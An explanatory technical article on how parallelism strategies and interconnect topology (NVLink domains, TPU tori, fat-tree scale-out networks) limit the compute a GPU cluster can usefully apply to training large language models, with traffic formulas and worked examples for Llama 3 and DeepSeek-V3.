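# How interconnect topology and scale-up domain size limit the training compute a GPU cluster can use

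## What a training cluster does in one step

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Training the largest models takes so much arithmetic that a single chip would need thousands of years, so developers spread the work over a cluster of thousands of accelerators joined by a network. An accelerator is a chip built for neural-network arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. People often call the number of accelerators in a cluster its "GPU count", even if they aren't GPUs.

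Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Multiplying the number of GPUs by each chip's peak speed and the length of the run gives the maximum FLOP the cluster could perform. Forecasters use this maximum to estimate the size of future training runs, and some laws impose requirements on models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Actual runs fall short of the maximum by an amount that depends partly on which chips connect to which (the interconnect topology) and how many share the fastest links (the scale-up domain size).

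### One step, and then the next

Training text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to large-scale training, divides a training step on one GPU into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of token sequences layer by layer and predicts each next token. A single number, the loss, measures how far the predictions were from the real text. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Last, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust all the weights in a way that should reduce the loss. The cycle then repeats with the next batch.

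The batch is all the tokens that the cluster processes between two updates of the weights. Hugging Face puts the usual batch size for recent models at roughly 4 to 60 million tokens. In its example, a DeepSeek model trained on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, which takes about 230,000 steps.

In the simplest arrangement on a cluster, every GPU holds its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, so each computes different gradients. Before the update, the GPUs have to combine these gradients over the network, because the copies stay identical only if they all receive the same update. Large runs also split the model itself across GPUs, since it would not fit in one GPU's memory, and each such split requires additional exchanges.

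A training step can't properly begin until the previous one has finished, because each gradient describes the effect of changing the current weights, and every update changes those weights. The layers within a step also have to run in order, since each needs the output of the one before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, treat these two serial dependencies, between batches and between layers, as the main obstacle to ever larger runs.

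A developer can use additional GPUs in two ways. One is to process more tokens per step, so each GPU does as much arithmetic as before between exchanges, but the batch grows with the cluster. The other is to keep the batch the same size and divide its arithmetic among more GPUs. With a batch of 60 million tokens, each GPU does 6,000 tokens' worth of work on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, 600 on 100,000, and 60 on a million. Each GPU finishes its share sooner, but the exchanges do not shrink in proportion, and at some point they take longer than the arithmetic. Adding chips then no longer brings a proportional gain in speed, and *How to Scale Your Model*, an online book, calls such a run "communication bound."

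*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, Allen Institute for AI, 2026) reports how much the amount of work per exchange affects training speed. The team trained an eight-layer model on eight GPUs in one server, with a full copy on each GPU and gradients combined once per step. The GPUs ran the model's arithmetic at 25% of their peak speed with batches of about 130,000 tokens, and at 41% with batches of about 4.2 million. The larger batch involved 32 times as much arithmetic per step, while the once-per-step work stayed the same size. Each measurement comes from a single run, and the experiment measured only speed, so it doesn't show whether the model learned as much from each token at the larger batch size. Possibly learning less per token is the drawback of the first option, discussed below as a second kind of loss.

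### Six operations per parameter per token

Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Nearly all the work is multiplying matrices of weights by the numbers that represent the tokens. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes another 4 FLOP because it needs two computations of the same size, one for the gradients of the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own backward pass, and one for the gradients of the weights. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on the design of sparse models, gives the same breakdown of 2 + 2 + 2.

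Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that the tripling follows from the shapes of the matrices. Multiplying an I × K matrix A by a K × J matrix B takes I·J·K multiply-and-add operations. In the backward pass, the gradient for A is the product of an I × J matrix and a J × K matrix, and the gradient for B is the product of a K × I matrix and an I × J matrix. Each of these products also takes I·J·K operations.

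The word "active" matters because most large models are now mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Kimi K3, a 2026 model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to a survey of published models by Tao and colleagues. By the rule, training it takes about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If every token used every parameter, the figure would be 27 times as high. The cluster still has to store, synchronize and update the inactive parameters, so a sparse model does less useful arithmetic for the same traffic.

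The rule leaves out some operations. The largest omission is in attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on other tokens in its sequence. Attention compares tokens with one another, which takes arithmetic that involves no weights. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) adds attention as a separate term on top of the 6. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ignore it, reasoning that sequences during most of training are much shorter than the model's layers are wide. The rule will underestimate the arithmetic when training uses very long sequences.

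### Peak, delivered and effective compute

The arithmetic a cluster could do and the arithmetic that ends up improving a model are different quantities, and three terms keep them apart.

- **Peak compute** = GPU count × peak FLOP/s per GPU × duration in seconds.
- **Delivered compute** = peak compute × utilization, where utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic.
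- **Effective training compute** = delivered compute minus what an oversized batch wastes.

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, could perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilization, it would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. By the 6-FLOP rule, that is enough to train a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters on roughly 50 trillion tokens.

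The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the cluster a model needs. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 40% utilization and 60 days of training, they estimate that this would take 18,478 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Meta reported using more than 16,000. Because the utilization and training time are assumed, the match confirms only the order of magnitude.

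A GPU's peak speed depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. For training on its newest GPU, the Rubin, NVIDIA lists 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 in 4-bit. Peak speed for the same number of GPUs can therefore differ almost ninefold, so a utilization figure means little unless the reader knows which peak it is based on.

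To save memory, GPUs often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. The usual measure of utilization, model FLOP utilization (MFU), excludes this recomputation. Hugging Face explains that a GPU with enough memory to avoid recomputation might perform fewer operations in total and finish sooner, so it should score higher on a fair measure.

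Delivered compute is lower than peak because chips wait, run below full speed, or perform operations that do nothing for the model. The network is only one cause, so the whole shortfall should not be attributed to it. Tao and colleagues reached 40% utilization on B300 GPUs with a 12.9-billion-parameter model that they did not split across GPUs. They reached 34% in the same number format with a 296-billion-parameter model whose experts and layers they did split. They warn that such configurations differ in too many respects to form a controlled comparison. Still, most of the shortfall was already present with the unsplit model, and it comes from things like moving data between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, or running many small operations instead of a few large ones.

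The step from delivered to effective compute covers operations that the chips do perform but that teach the model little. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, because it averages over more text. Past a certain point, which researchers call the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate enough, and additional tokens in the same step bring the model forward by less than they would have in a later step. Hugging Face describes very large batches as making less use of each token. Suppose that the 10,000-GPU run needs 20% more tokens to reach a given loss than it would have needed with a smaller batch. Its effective training compute is then 3.1 × 10^25 divided by 1.2, or about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. (Some forecasters use "effective compute" for something else, compute multiplied by progress in algorithms.)

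Utilization does not measure this second loss, and raising utilization can make the loss worse. A developer whose GPUs spend too long waiting can raise utilization by enlarging the batch, as in the eight-GPU experiment. If the batch was already large, part of the extra delivered compute is wasted. High utilization is therefore weak evidence that a run is using its GPUs well, unless the batch size is also known.

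### Three tiers of network

How soon a developer has to choose between these losses depends on how fast data can move, which depends on how far it has to go. A large cluster has up to three tiers of network.

The fastest links join the GPUs within a scale-up domain, which may be the 8 GPUs of one server or the 72 of a rack. In Nvidia's 72-GPU GB300 NVL72 rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others over NVLink, Nvidia's own interconnect, and receive data at the same rate, according to *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia advertises 130 terabytes per second for the whole rack, or about 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions.

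The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects scale-up domains on one site. Over this network, a GPU in the same rack has 100 gigabytes per second each way, a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth. That is the adapter's speed, and a GPU may get less in practice. Xu and colleagues point out that on some systems several accelerators share an adapter, that messages pass through several stages of switches, and that traffic from the rest of the cluster can delay them.

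A third tier joins separate sites. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network for a one-gigawatt cluster spread over several data center buildings, and its links to other regions. Meta provides 16 to 48 petabits per second (2 to 6 million gigabytes per second) between a pair of regions, shared by all the GPUs at either end. The connection from the network inside a building up to this tier also has less bandwidth than the network below, typically by a factor of about 4.5. If all the GPUs in a building sent data out at once, a GPU that usually has 100 gigabytes per second would get about 22.

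A GPU running at 10^15 FLOP/s could perform about 1,100 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive over NVLink, 10,000 over the scale-out network, and about 45,000 over a link between buildings at 22 gigabytes per second. To keep the GPU busy, a training run must involve that much arithmetic for every byte sent over each link, and the GPU must do the arithmetic during the transfer. Dividing a batch more finely leaves less arithmetic per byte. A larger scale-up domain helps because more of the traffic can stay on the fast links.

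Two clusters with the same number of the same chips can differ in how many GPUs share a scale-up domain, how much bandwidth connects the domains, and whether all the GPUs are at one site. A GPU count shows none of these differences, so it can overstate the compute a training run can use. Estimating when it does, and by how much, has to start from the 35 or 40% utilization that well-run GPUs reach anyway, then measure how much further utilization falls as the cluster grows, or how much data the run wastes to prevent that fall.

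## How work is split and what each split sends over the network

Developers can divide a training run among GPUs by splitting the batch (data parallelism), the matrices within each layer (tensor parallelism), the stack of layers (pipeline parallelism) or the set of experts (expert parallelism). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that these are the only four methods. A matrix multiplication combines tokens with weights, so a developer can divide it only by tokens or by weights. Developers can also give different multiplications to different GPUs, by layer or by expert. Context parallelism, which divides each sequence by position, is a variant of data parallelism because it also gives different tokens to different GPUs.

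The GPUs then exchange either weights and their gradients, or activations, which are the numbers that represent a token as it passes through the layers. A bigger batch increases activation traffic but not weight and gradient traffic.

The traffic formulas below come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, a stack of L layers. Between layers, each token is a list of d_model numbers. Each layer has two weight matrices (or two per expert). The first expands the list to d_ff numbers, and the second shrinks it back. The batch contains b tokens, the model has N_p parameters in total, and N_DP, N_TP, N_PP and N_EP are the numbers of parts into which data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism divide the work. The formulas measure traffic in words, where a word is a single number (2 bytes in a 16-bit format).

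### Data parallelism

Data parallelism divides the batch among copies of the model, each on one GPU or group of GPUs. The forward pass requires no communication between copies. In the backward pass, the copies combine their gradients through an all-reduce, which sums the gradients and gives every copy the result.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the minimum traffic for an all-reduce. Suppose each of N GPUs has its own value for one gradient, and each one-word message can carry a partial sum. It takes at least N − 1 messages before any GPU has the full sum, and another N − 1 to send it to the others. Each GPU therefore receives at least 2(N − 1)/N words on average, which is nearly 2 when N is large. For a model with N_p gradients, each summed over N_DP GPUs, the total across the cluster is at least 2N_p(N_DP − 1) words per step.

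This transfer is relatively easy to overlap with computation. The GPUs can start sending a layer's gradients as soon as they have computed them, while the backward pass continues through the earlier layers, and they don't need the summed gradients until the weight update.

Memory is the first limit on plain data parallelism. With Adam, a common optimizer, each parameter takes about 10 bytes: 2 for the weight and 8 for the two running averages Adam keeps. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* calculates that a Google TPU v5p, with 96 GB of memory, could hold at most about 9 billion parameters this way, even before counting activations.

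Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), also known as ZeRO-3, removes most of the duplication. Each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer data. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs collect the missing weights from one another (an all-gather), and they discard them after use. In the backward pass they gather the weights again, then sum the gradients so that each GPU receives only the sums for its own slice (a reduce-scatter). An all-reduce is equivalent to a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, so FSDP's total traffic is only 1.5 times that of plain data parallelism. The extra all-gather happens during the forward pass, where it can overlap with that pass's computation. A milder version, ZeRO-1, splits only the optimizer data.

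### How many tokens each accelerator needs

Whether sharded data parallelism keeps an accelerator busy depends on how many tokens the accelerator processes per step. Let n be that number, C the accelerator's peak speed in FLOP/s, and W the network bandwidth in bytes per second. In the forward pass of one layer:

- The arithmetic takes 4 · n · d_model · d_ff / C seconds, because there are two matrices of d_model × d_ff weights and each weight needs 2 FLOP per token.
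- Gathering the weights takes 4 · d_model · d_ff / W seconds, because each weight is 2 bytes.

The gather finishes before the arithmetic if **n > C / W**. Model size cancels out. The same condition applies to the backward pass because it doubles both the arithmetic and the traffic.

For the TPU v5p, C is 4.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Its chips form a three-dimensional grid, with 180 GB/s of bandwidth along each axis. Each chip needs about 2,550 tokens per step if it uses one axis, or 850 if it uses all three. Using all three, a full pod of 8,960 chips would need batches of 7.6 million tokens.

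*How to Think About GPUs*, the same book's GPU chapter, lists the H100's peak as 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Eight H100s share a server, and their network adapters together provide 400 GB/s, or 50 GB/s per GPU. The server has to bring in each weight only once, because its GPUs can pass weights to one another over NVLink. The calculation therefore uses the full 400 GB/s, and each GPU needs 2,475 tokens. Inside a single server, where NVLink provides 450 GB/s per GPU, each GPU needs 2,200 tokens.

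At that rate, the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3 would have needed a batch of about 40 million tokens. Meta used 16 million, so with data parallelism alone the GPUs would have had to wait for the network. The requirement also rises when chips improve faster than networks. A B200 in an eight-GPU server performs 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s but has the same 50 GB/s of bandwidth to other servers, so it needs 5,625 tokens.

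These thresholds assume that both the chip and the network reach their advertised speeds. At 40% utilization the arithmetic takes two and a half times as long, which would reduce the H100's requirement to about 1,000 tokens. But GPUs tend to fall short of full bandwidth in an all-reduce, which raises the requirement again. Some switches can sum gradients themselves, which in theory halves the traffic of an all-reduce. The GPU chapter puts the practical gain at closer to 30%, roughly enough to make up for the bandwidth shortfall.

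Sparse models need far more tokens per GPU, because inactive experts add traffic but no arithmetic. If a layer has E experts and each token uses k of them, the test becomes **n > (E / k) · (C / W)**. An open-weight OpenAI model with 128 experts, 4 of them active, would need 32 × 2,475, or about 79,000 tokens per H100. On 16,000 GPUs, that would be a batch of 1.3 billion tokens, about 20 times the top of the usual range. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts, which gives the same factor of 32, but even its batches of 63 million tokens came to only about 31,000 tokens for each of its 2,048 GPUs. Developers of such models therefore have to divide the weights as well as the batch.

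### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every weight matrix. Developers usually cut along d_ff, so each GPU computes some of the layer's d_ff intermediate values and multiplies them by the matching slice of the second matrix. This produces a partial sum for each of the d_model outputs. The GPUs then add up these partial sums for every token with an all-reduce, and the backward pass requires another.

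The cluster sends 4Lb · d_model(N_TP − 1) words per step. When N_TP is large, cutting the matrices along both dimensions sends less data, about 8bL√(d_ff · d_model · N_TP) words. If d_ff is four times d_model, this happens above eight GPUs. Both formulas treat attention as part of the same block. Xu and colleagues, in their example for Llama 3.1 405B, assume two all-reduces per layer in the forward direction, which would double the traffic.

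These transfers are hard to overlap with computation, because the next multiplication needs the sums. Part of the wait is also fixed, regardless of how much data is sent. Xu and colleagues model the time an exchange takes as the number of consecutive rounds times the delay per round, plus the bytes sent divided by the bandwidth. In a ring of eight GPUs, an all-reduce takes 14 rounds, and training repeats the exchange in layer after layer.

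In a tensor split, the forward arithmetic for one layer takes 4b · d_model · d_ff / (N_TP · C) seconds, and moving the activations takes about 4b · d_model / W seconds. The arithmetic takes longer than the communication if **d_ff / N_TP > C / W**. On H100s linked by NVLink, this requires each GPU's slice of the layer to be wider than about 2,200. The batch size cancels out, so processing more tokens can't fix a communication-bound tensor split.

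For a width of about 28,000, as in Llama 3 70B, the limit is 11 to 13 GPUs, which in practice means the 8 GPUs of one server. *How to Think About GPUs* gives a theoretical limit of up to 19 GPUs across two servers. Halving the bytes per number doesn't change the limit if it also doubles the chip's speed, because both sides of the test change by the same factor.

Xu and colleagues calculate how much data a single exchange sends in Llama 3.1 405B. Each token is a list of 16,384 numbers, so 8,192 tokens at 2 bytes per number come to 268 MB. In an eight-way all-reduce around a ring, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 times that amount, or about 470 MB. This requires 235 GB/s per GPU to finish in 2 milliseconds, or 470 GB/s to finish in 1. Their example is a deployed model reading a long prompt, but the forward pass in training involves the same exchange.

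The effect of a 1 or 2 millisecond delay depends on how long the arithmetic takes. One of this model's 126 layers has about 3.2 billion parameters, so processing 8,192 tokens requires about 5.3 × 10^13 FLOP. Eight H100s at peak speed would take 6.6 milliseconds to do this. Two all-reduces at NVLink's 450 GB/s would take 2.1 milliseconds, which is tolerable. If the eight GPUs were in eight different servers, at 50 GB/s each, the two all-reduces would take 19 milliseconds, almost three times as long as the arithmetic.

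### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a consecutive block of layers called a stage. Each token's activations cross from one stage to the next in the forward pass, and the corresponding gradients cross back in the backward pass. N_PP stages have N_PP − 1 boundaries between them, so the traffic is 2b · d_model(N_PP − 1) words per step.

Pipeline stages send very little data for the amount of arithmetic they do. For training, Llama 3.1 405B was split into 16 stages of about 25 billion parameters each. In the forward pass, a stage performs about 50 billion FLOP per token and sends 33 kilobytes to the next stage, or 1.5 million FLOP per byte. An H100 with 50 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth needs only about 20,000 FLOP per byte to stay busy.

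The drawback is idle time. If the whole batch went through the pipeline in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another, so the second stage can work on the first microbatch while the first stage works on the second. Some idle time, called the bubble, remains at the beginning and end of each step.

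Its size is easy to work out for the simplest schedule, with P stages and m microbatches. In the forward pass, the last stage waits P − 1 turns for the first microbatch to arrive and then works for m turns. The backward pass runs the same pattern in reverse. Every stage has the same amount of work, so each is idle for the same fraction of the time:

**Bubble = (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)**

With 4 stages and 4 microbatches, the GPUs are idle 3/7 (43%) of the time. Increasing the number of microbatches to 12 reduces this to 20%.

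Longer pipelines need many more microbatches to keep the GPUs busy. Llama 3's batch of 16 million tokens, divided among 128 copies of the model, leaves about 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens for each copy. If each sequence were one microbatch, the simple schedule with 16 stages would leave the GPUs idle for 15/31 of the time, or 48%. Reducing the idle time to 19% would take 64 microbatches, and reducing it to 5.5% would take 256.

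Making microbatches smaller can also slow training, because each GPU has to reread its weights from its own memory for every microbatch. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Microbatches of fewer than about 300 tokens therefore leave its arithmetic units idle some of the time, however fast the network is.

Interleaving shrinks the bubble without smaller microbatches. Each stage gets several separate blocks of layers instead of one consecutive block. With 32 layers and 4 stages, the first stage might have layers 1 to 4 and 17 to 20. Each microbatch then goes through the pipeline twice, spending half as long at each stage per pass, so work reaches the last stage in half the time. If each stage has i blocks, the bubble falls to (P − 1)/(P − 1 + i·m), provided there are at least as many microbatches as stages. In the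 16-stage example, four blocks per stage would reduce the idle time from 48% to 19%, as much as quadrupling the number of microbatches. Traffic rises to 2b · d_model(N_PP · i − 1) words, but this is usually worthwhile because pipelines send so little data.

Zero-bubble schedules split the backward pass into two computations. The preceding stage needs only the gradients of the layer's inputs, so the GPU computes those first and can leave the gradients of the weights until it would otherwise be idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report that one such schedule, ZB-H2, eliminates the bubble if there are at least 2P − 1 microbatches for P stages, or 31 for 16 stages. It takes about twice as much memory as interleaving. In practice some idle time can remain, because stages differ in speed and passing data between them takes time.

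Pipelining also interferes with data parallelism. With full sharding, a stage would have to gather its weights again for every microbatch, and only one microbatch's computation could overlap with each transfer. The data-parallel copies also can't finish summing a stage's gradients until its last microbatch has gone through, which leaves less time to overlap that exchange with computation. For these reasons, *How to Think About GPUs* recommends combining pipelining with ZeRO-1 rather than full sharding.

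### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism splits the experts in each mixture-of-experts layer across GPUs. In each layer, a small network called a router picks the experts for each token. The GPUs send each token's activations to the GPUs that hold its experts, which then send the results back. Both transfers are all-to-all exchanges, in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU. The backward pass repeats both transfers.

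Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for the traffic is 2b · d_model(L − 1)(N_EP − 1)/N_EP words per step. The fraction (N_EP − 1)/N_EP is the chance that a token's next expert is on a different GPU. The formula assumes that each token uses one expert per layer and goes directly from that expert to the next layer's. Most current models send each token to several experts per layer and then combine their outputs. With eight experts, the traffic could be up to 16 times as high, because each token makes eight trips out and eight back instead of the single trip the formula counts.

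For one token and one expert, the round trip in the forward pass takes 4 · d_model bytes, and the expert performs 4 · d_model · d_ff FLOP, where d_ff is the width of a single expert. The arithmetic therefore takes longer than the transfer if **d_ff > C / W**. Batch size again cancels out. W is the bandwidth of a single GPU, because each expert's data goes to one destination and the server's GPUs have no transfer to share. On H100s, the threshold is a width of about 2,200 over NVLink and almost 20,000 over the scale-out network. *How to Think About GPUs* derives the same condition for spreading experts over many servers. The condition is easier to meet with only two servers, because several of a token's experts are then likely to be in the same server, and one copy of the token can cross the network for all of them.

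Xu and colleagues estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-V3 by assuming that a GPU sends each of 512 tokens, a list of 7,168 numbers, to eight experts that are all on other GPUs. The GPU sends 59 MB and receives about the same amount back. Completing both transfers in 1 millisecond requires 117 GB/s per GPU, and completing them in 0.5 milliseconds requires 235 GB/s. At 50 GB/s, the transfers would take 2.3 milliseconds.

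An expert can't process a token until it arrives, so a GPU can hide the transfer time only by processing other tokens or running parts of the model that every token uses. Routing is also uneven. If the router sends many tokens to the same expert, that expert's GPU receives a burst of data and finishes late, while the other GPUs wait. The formula ignores this because it assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly.

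### Context parallelism

Developers use context parallelism when single sequences are very long. It gives each GPU a run of consecutive positions from the same sequence. Multiplications by weight matrices treat each token separately, so they work as in data parallelism, and the GPUs still have to add up gradients at the end. But in attention, a token has to draw on tokens held by other GPUs, so in every layer the GPUs exchange two lists of numbers for each token, called its key and its value. In ring attention, they pass the keys and values around in a circle, and each GPU works on one portion while receiving the next.

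A rough estimate gives the same ratio again. Suppose N GPUs share a sequence of S tokens, and keys and values are each as wide as the activations. In each layer, a GPU receives about 4 · S · d_model bytes and performs 4 · (S/N) · S · d_model FLOP of attention arithmetic. The arithmetic takes longer than the transfer if **S / N > C / W**, so each GPU needs a few thousand positions of the sequence. The real threshold could be higher because tokens attend only to earlier positions, which halves the arithmetic, or much lower because many models use narrower keys and values. Either way, the transfer is harder to hide when the sequence is shorter, so short sequences aren't worth dividing.

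### Combining the methods

In all four tests with C/W on the right, cutting a dimension into more parts leaves each GPU with a smaller piece, and communication takes longer than computation once that piece is smaller than C/W. Cutting several dimensions a little can therefore be better than cutting one a lot. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a general formula for the traffic from cutting a matrix multiplication along all three dimensions. For a multiplication of two n × n matrices on eight GPUs, cutting one dimension into eight sends 14n² words, while cutting each dimension in two sends 6n².

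Large runs combine these splits. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*, a page of training benchmarks, lists the tensor, pipeline, context and expert sizes as settings of a single run. Llama 3 used 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. The table applies the formulas to Llama 3.1 405B with this layout, a batch of 16 million tokens, one block of layers per stage and 2-byte words.

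| Method | What the GPUs send | Words per step, whole cluster | GB per GPU per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients and updated weights | 2N_p(N_DP − 1) | 13 |
| Tensor | Activations, in every layer | 4Lb · d_model(N_TP − 1), or about 8bL√(d_ff · d_model · N_TP) for large N_TP | 113 |
| Pipeline | Activations, between stages | 2b · d_model(N_PP · i − 1) | 1 |
| Expert | Activations, in every mixture-of-experts layer | 2b · d_model(L − 1)(N_EP − 1)/N_EP | None (the model has no experts) |

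Tensor parallelism connects the fewest GPUs but accounts for 113 GB, almost nine-tenths of the traffic. With two all-reduces per layer, this would double to 226 GB. At 40% utilization, a step takes about 6 seconds. Sending the 113 GB takes a quarter of a second over NVLink but 2.3 seconds at 50 GB/s, and the GPUs would spend most of those 2.3 seconds waiting. The 13 GB of data-parallel traffic also takes a quarter of a second at 50 GB/s, but much of this can overlap with the backward pass, which lasts about 4 seconds. The pipeline's 1 GB takes 0.02 seconds.

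Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain and let data and pipeline traffic cross the scale-out network. They also strongly prefer to keep expert parallelism inside, but it can cross servers with extra engineering. DeepSeek split DeepSeek-V3's experts across 64 GPUs in eight servers, even though the experts are narrow, and had to restrict how tokens crossed between servers. *How to Think About GPUs* warns that all-to-all exchanges across servers may not reach even half the nominal bandwidth.

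Keeping the tensor split inside a scale-up domain limits how a cluster can grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that if all links were equally fast and only total traffic mattered, a developer with 16 times as many GPUs should double both the data and pipeline splits and quadruple the tensor split. But a tensor split that already fills its scale-up domain can't quadruple without extending onto the slower network. For a dense model, most of the additional GPUs then have to go to data or pipeline parallelism. Both divide the batch into smaller pieces, so the size of the domain helps determine the batch floor, the smallest batch that keeps the whole cluster busy.

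## The scale-up domains and network layouts that vendors build

How fast a group of chips can exchange data depends on how many chips share the links, how fast each link is, and how the links are arranged. Some layouts send data straight to its destination, while others pass it through several chips on the way, which takes up bandwidth at each one.

### Switches, meshes and tori

NVIDIA connects the GPUs of a scale-up domain through a set of switch chips that forward traffic between them, so any GPU can reach any other in one hop. Sul and colleagues describe the fabric in the 72-GPU racks as non-blocking, meaning all the GPUs can send at full speed at once, provided they don't all send to the same place. A developer can form a tensor-parallel or expert-parallel group from any GPUs in the rack, and each GPU will have its full bandwidth for traffic within the group.

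In a full mesh, every chip has a direct link to every other chip, with no switches, as in AMD's eight-GPU MI300X servers. Each of N chips needs N − 1 links, so 8 chips need 28 links in total and 72 chips would need 2,556. Xu and colleagues therefore consider full meshes practical mainly within a board or a server. Each link also connects only one pair of chips, so two GPUs that exchange data directly in an eight-GPU mesh use only a seventh of their bandwidth.

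In a torus, each chip has links only to its nearest neighbours. Google arranges its TPUs in a three-dimensional grid, where each chip has two neighbours along each axis and the last chip in a row links back to the first. Each chip needs six links no matter how large the grid is, so Google can build pods of 9,216 TPU7x (Ironwood) chips. Data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between.

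Google also uses optical circuit switches to rearrange the grid. It wires the chips into cubes of 4 × 4 × 4, with copper inside each cube, and runs optical fibres from the cube's faces to switches that use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another. The switches set up fixed connections before a job starts, so Google can assemble cubes into the shape the job needs or leave out a cube that has failed. They can't route individual messages. The 64 chips in a cube have 384 link ends, and only the 96 on the faces leave the cube, so three-quarters of all links can be copper.

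### The same exchange on a switch and on a torus

Suppose 16 chips can each send 400 GB/s and receive 400 GB/s. One system connects them all to a switch, and another arranges them in a 4 × 4 torus, where each chip has four 100 GB/s links.

First, the chips sum 1.6 GB of gradients with an all-reduce. Each chip has to send 2 × 15/16 × 1.6 GB, or 3 GB, which takes 7.5 milliseconds on the switch. The torus is just as fast. Its links form two separate loops, each passing through all 16 chips, and data can travel both ways around each loop. The chips can divide the gradients into quarters and send one quarter in each direction around each loop. This keeps all four links of every chip busy the whole time, and each chip sends data only to its neighbours.

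Next, the chips perform an all-to-all. Each has 1.6 GB to distribute, 0.1 GB for every chip including itself, so it sends 1.5 GB. On the switch, this takes 3.75 milliseconds. On the torus, four of the other chips are one hop away, six are two hops away, four are three hops away and one is four hops away, a total of 32 hops. Each 0.1 GB piece crosses one link per hop, so each chip's data adds 3.2 GB of traffic to the links. The exchange takes 8 milliseconds, more than twice as long as on the switch.

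The difference grows with the size of the torus. In a cube with s chips along each edge (where s is even), data travels an average of s/4 hops along each axis, or 3s/4 hops in total. A TPU7x has 600 GB/s each way across its six links. In an all-to-all across a 4 × 4 × 4 block, data travels three hops on average, which leaves 200 GB/s per chip. In a 16 × 16 × 16 block of 4,096 chips, the average is twelve hops, which leaves 50 GB/s, the same as an H100 gets from its adapter to the scale-out network. An all-reduce of a large tensor across those 4,096 chips could still use nearly the full 600 GB/s. These figures are best cases because they ignore congestion and the delay at each hop.

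Comparing systems by domain size alone can therefore be misleading. Expert parallelism relies on all-to-all exchanges, so it can benefit more from 72 GPUs on a switch at 900 GB/s than from thousands of chips in a torus. The torus is better for summing gradients across thousands of chips, because bandwidth drops to 100 GB/s per GPU for traffic leaving a 72-GPU rack. Comparing bandwidth per chip can also be misleading, because a tensor-parallel group along one axis of a TPU pod uses only two of each chip's six links, or 200 GB/s, unless the developer spreads the group over more axes.

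### Scale-out networks and oversubscription

Scale-out networks are usually fat trees, in which GPUs connect to leaf switches and leaf switches connect to spine switches. If each leaf has as much bandwidth up to the spine as down to its GPUs, the network can in principle carry any pattern of traffic at full speed. Two tiers of r-port switches can then serve up to r²/2 GPU ports, because each leaf uses half its ports for GPUs and each spine switch can reach r leaves. A network with more GPU ports than that needs a third tier.

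Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*, reports that Meta will connect its Vera Rubin systems with NVIDIA's Spectrum-6, an Ethernet switch chip that handles 102.4 terabits per second. One chip can support 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second, so two tiers of these switches could serve 8,192 GPU ports. If each chip's capacity is instead split into 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second, two tiers could serve 131,072. Designers can therefore build very large clusters by giving each GPU a slower port on each of several parallel networks.

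Many clusters arrange the leaf switches in rails, where the first GPU of every server connects to one leaf switch, the second GPU to another, and so on. This suits data parallelism. When a developer splits each layer across the eight GPUs of a server, the GPUs that hold the same slice are in the same position in their servers and can sum its gradients through a single switch. A GPU that needs to reach a different position in another server can first pass its data over NVLink to the GPU in its own server that is on the destination's rail.

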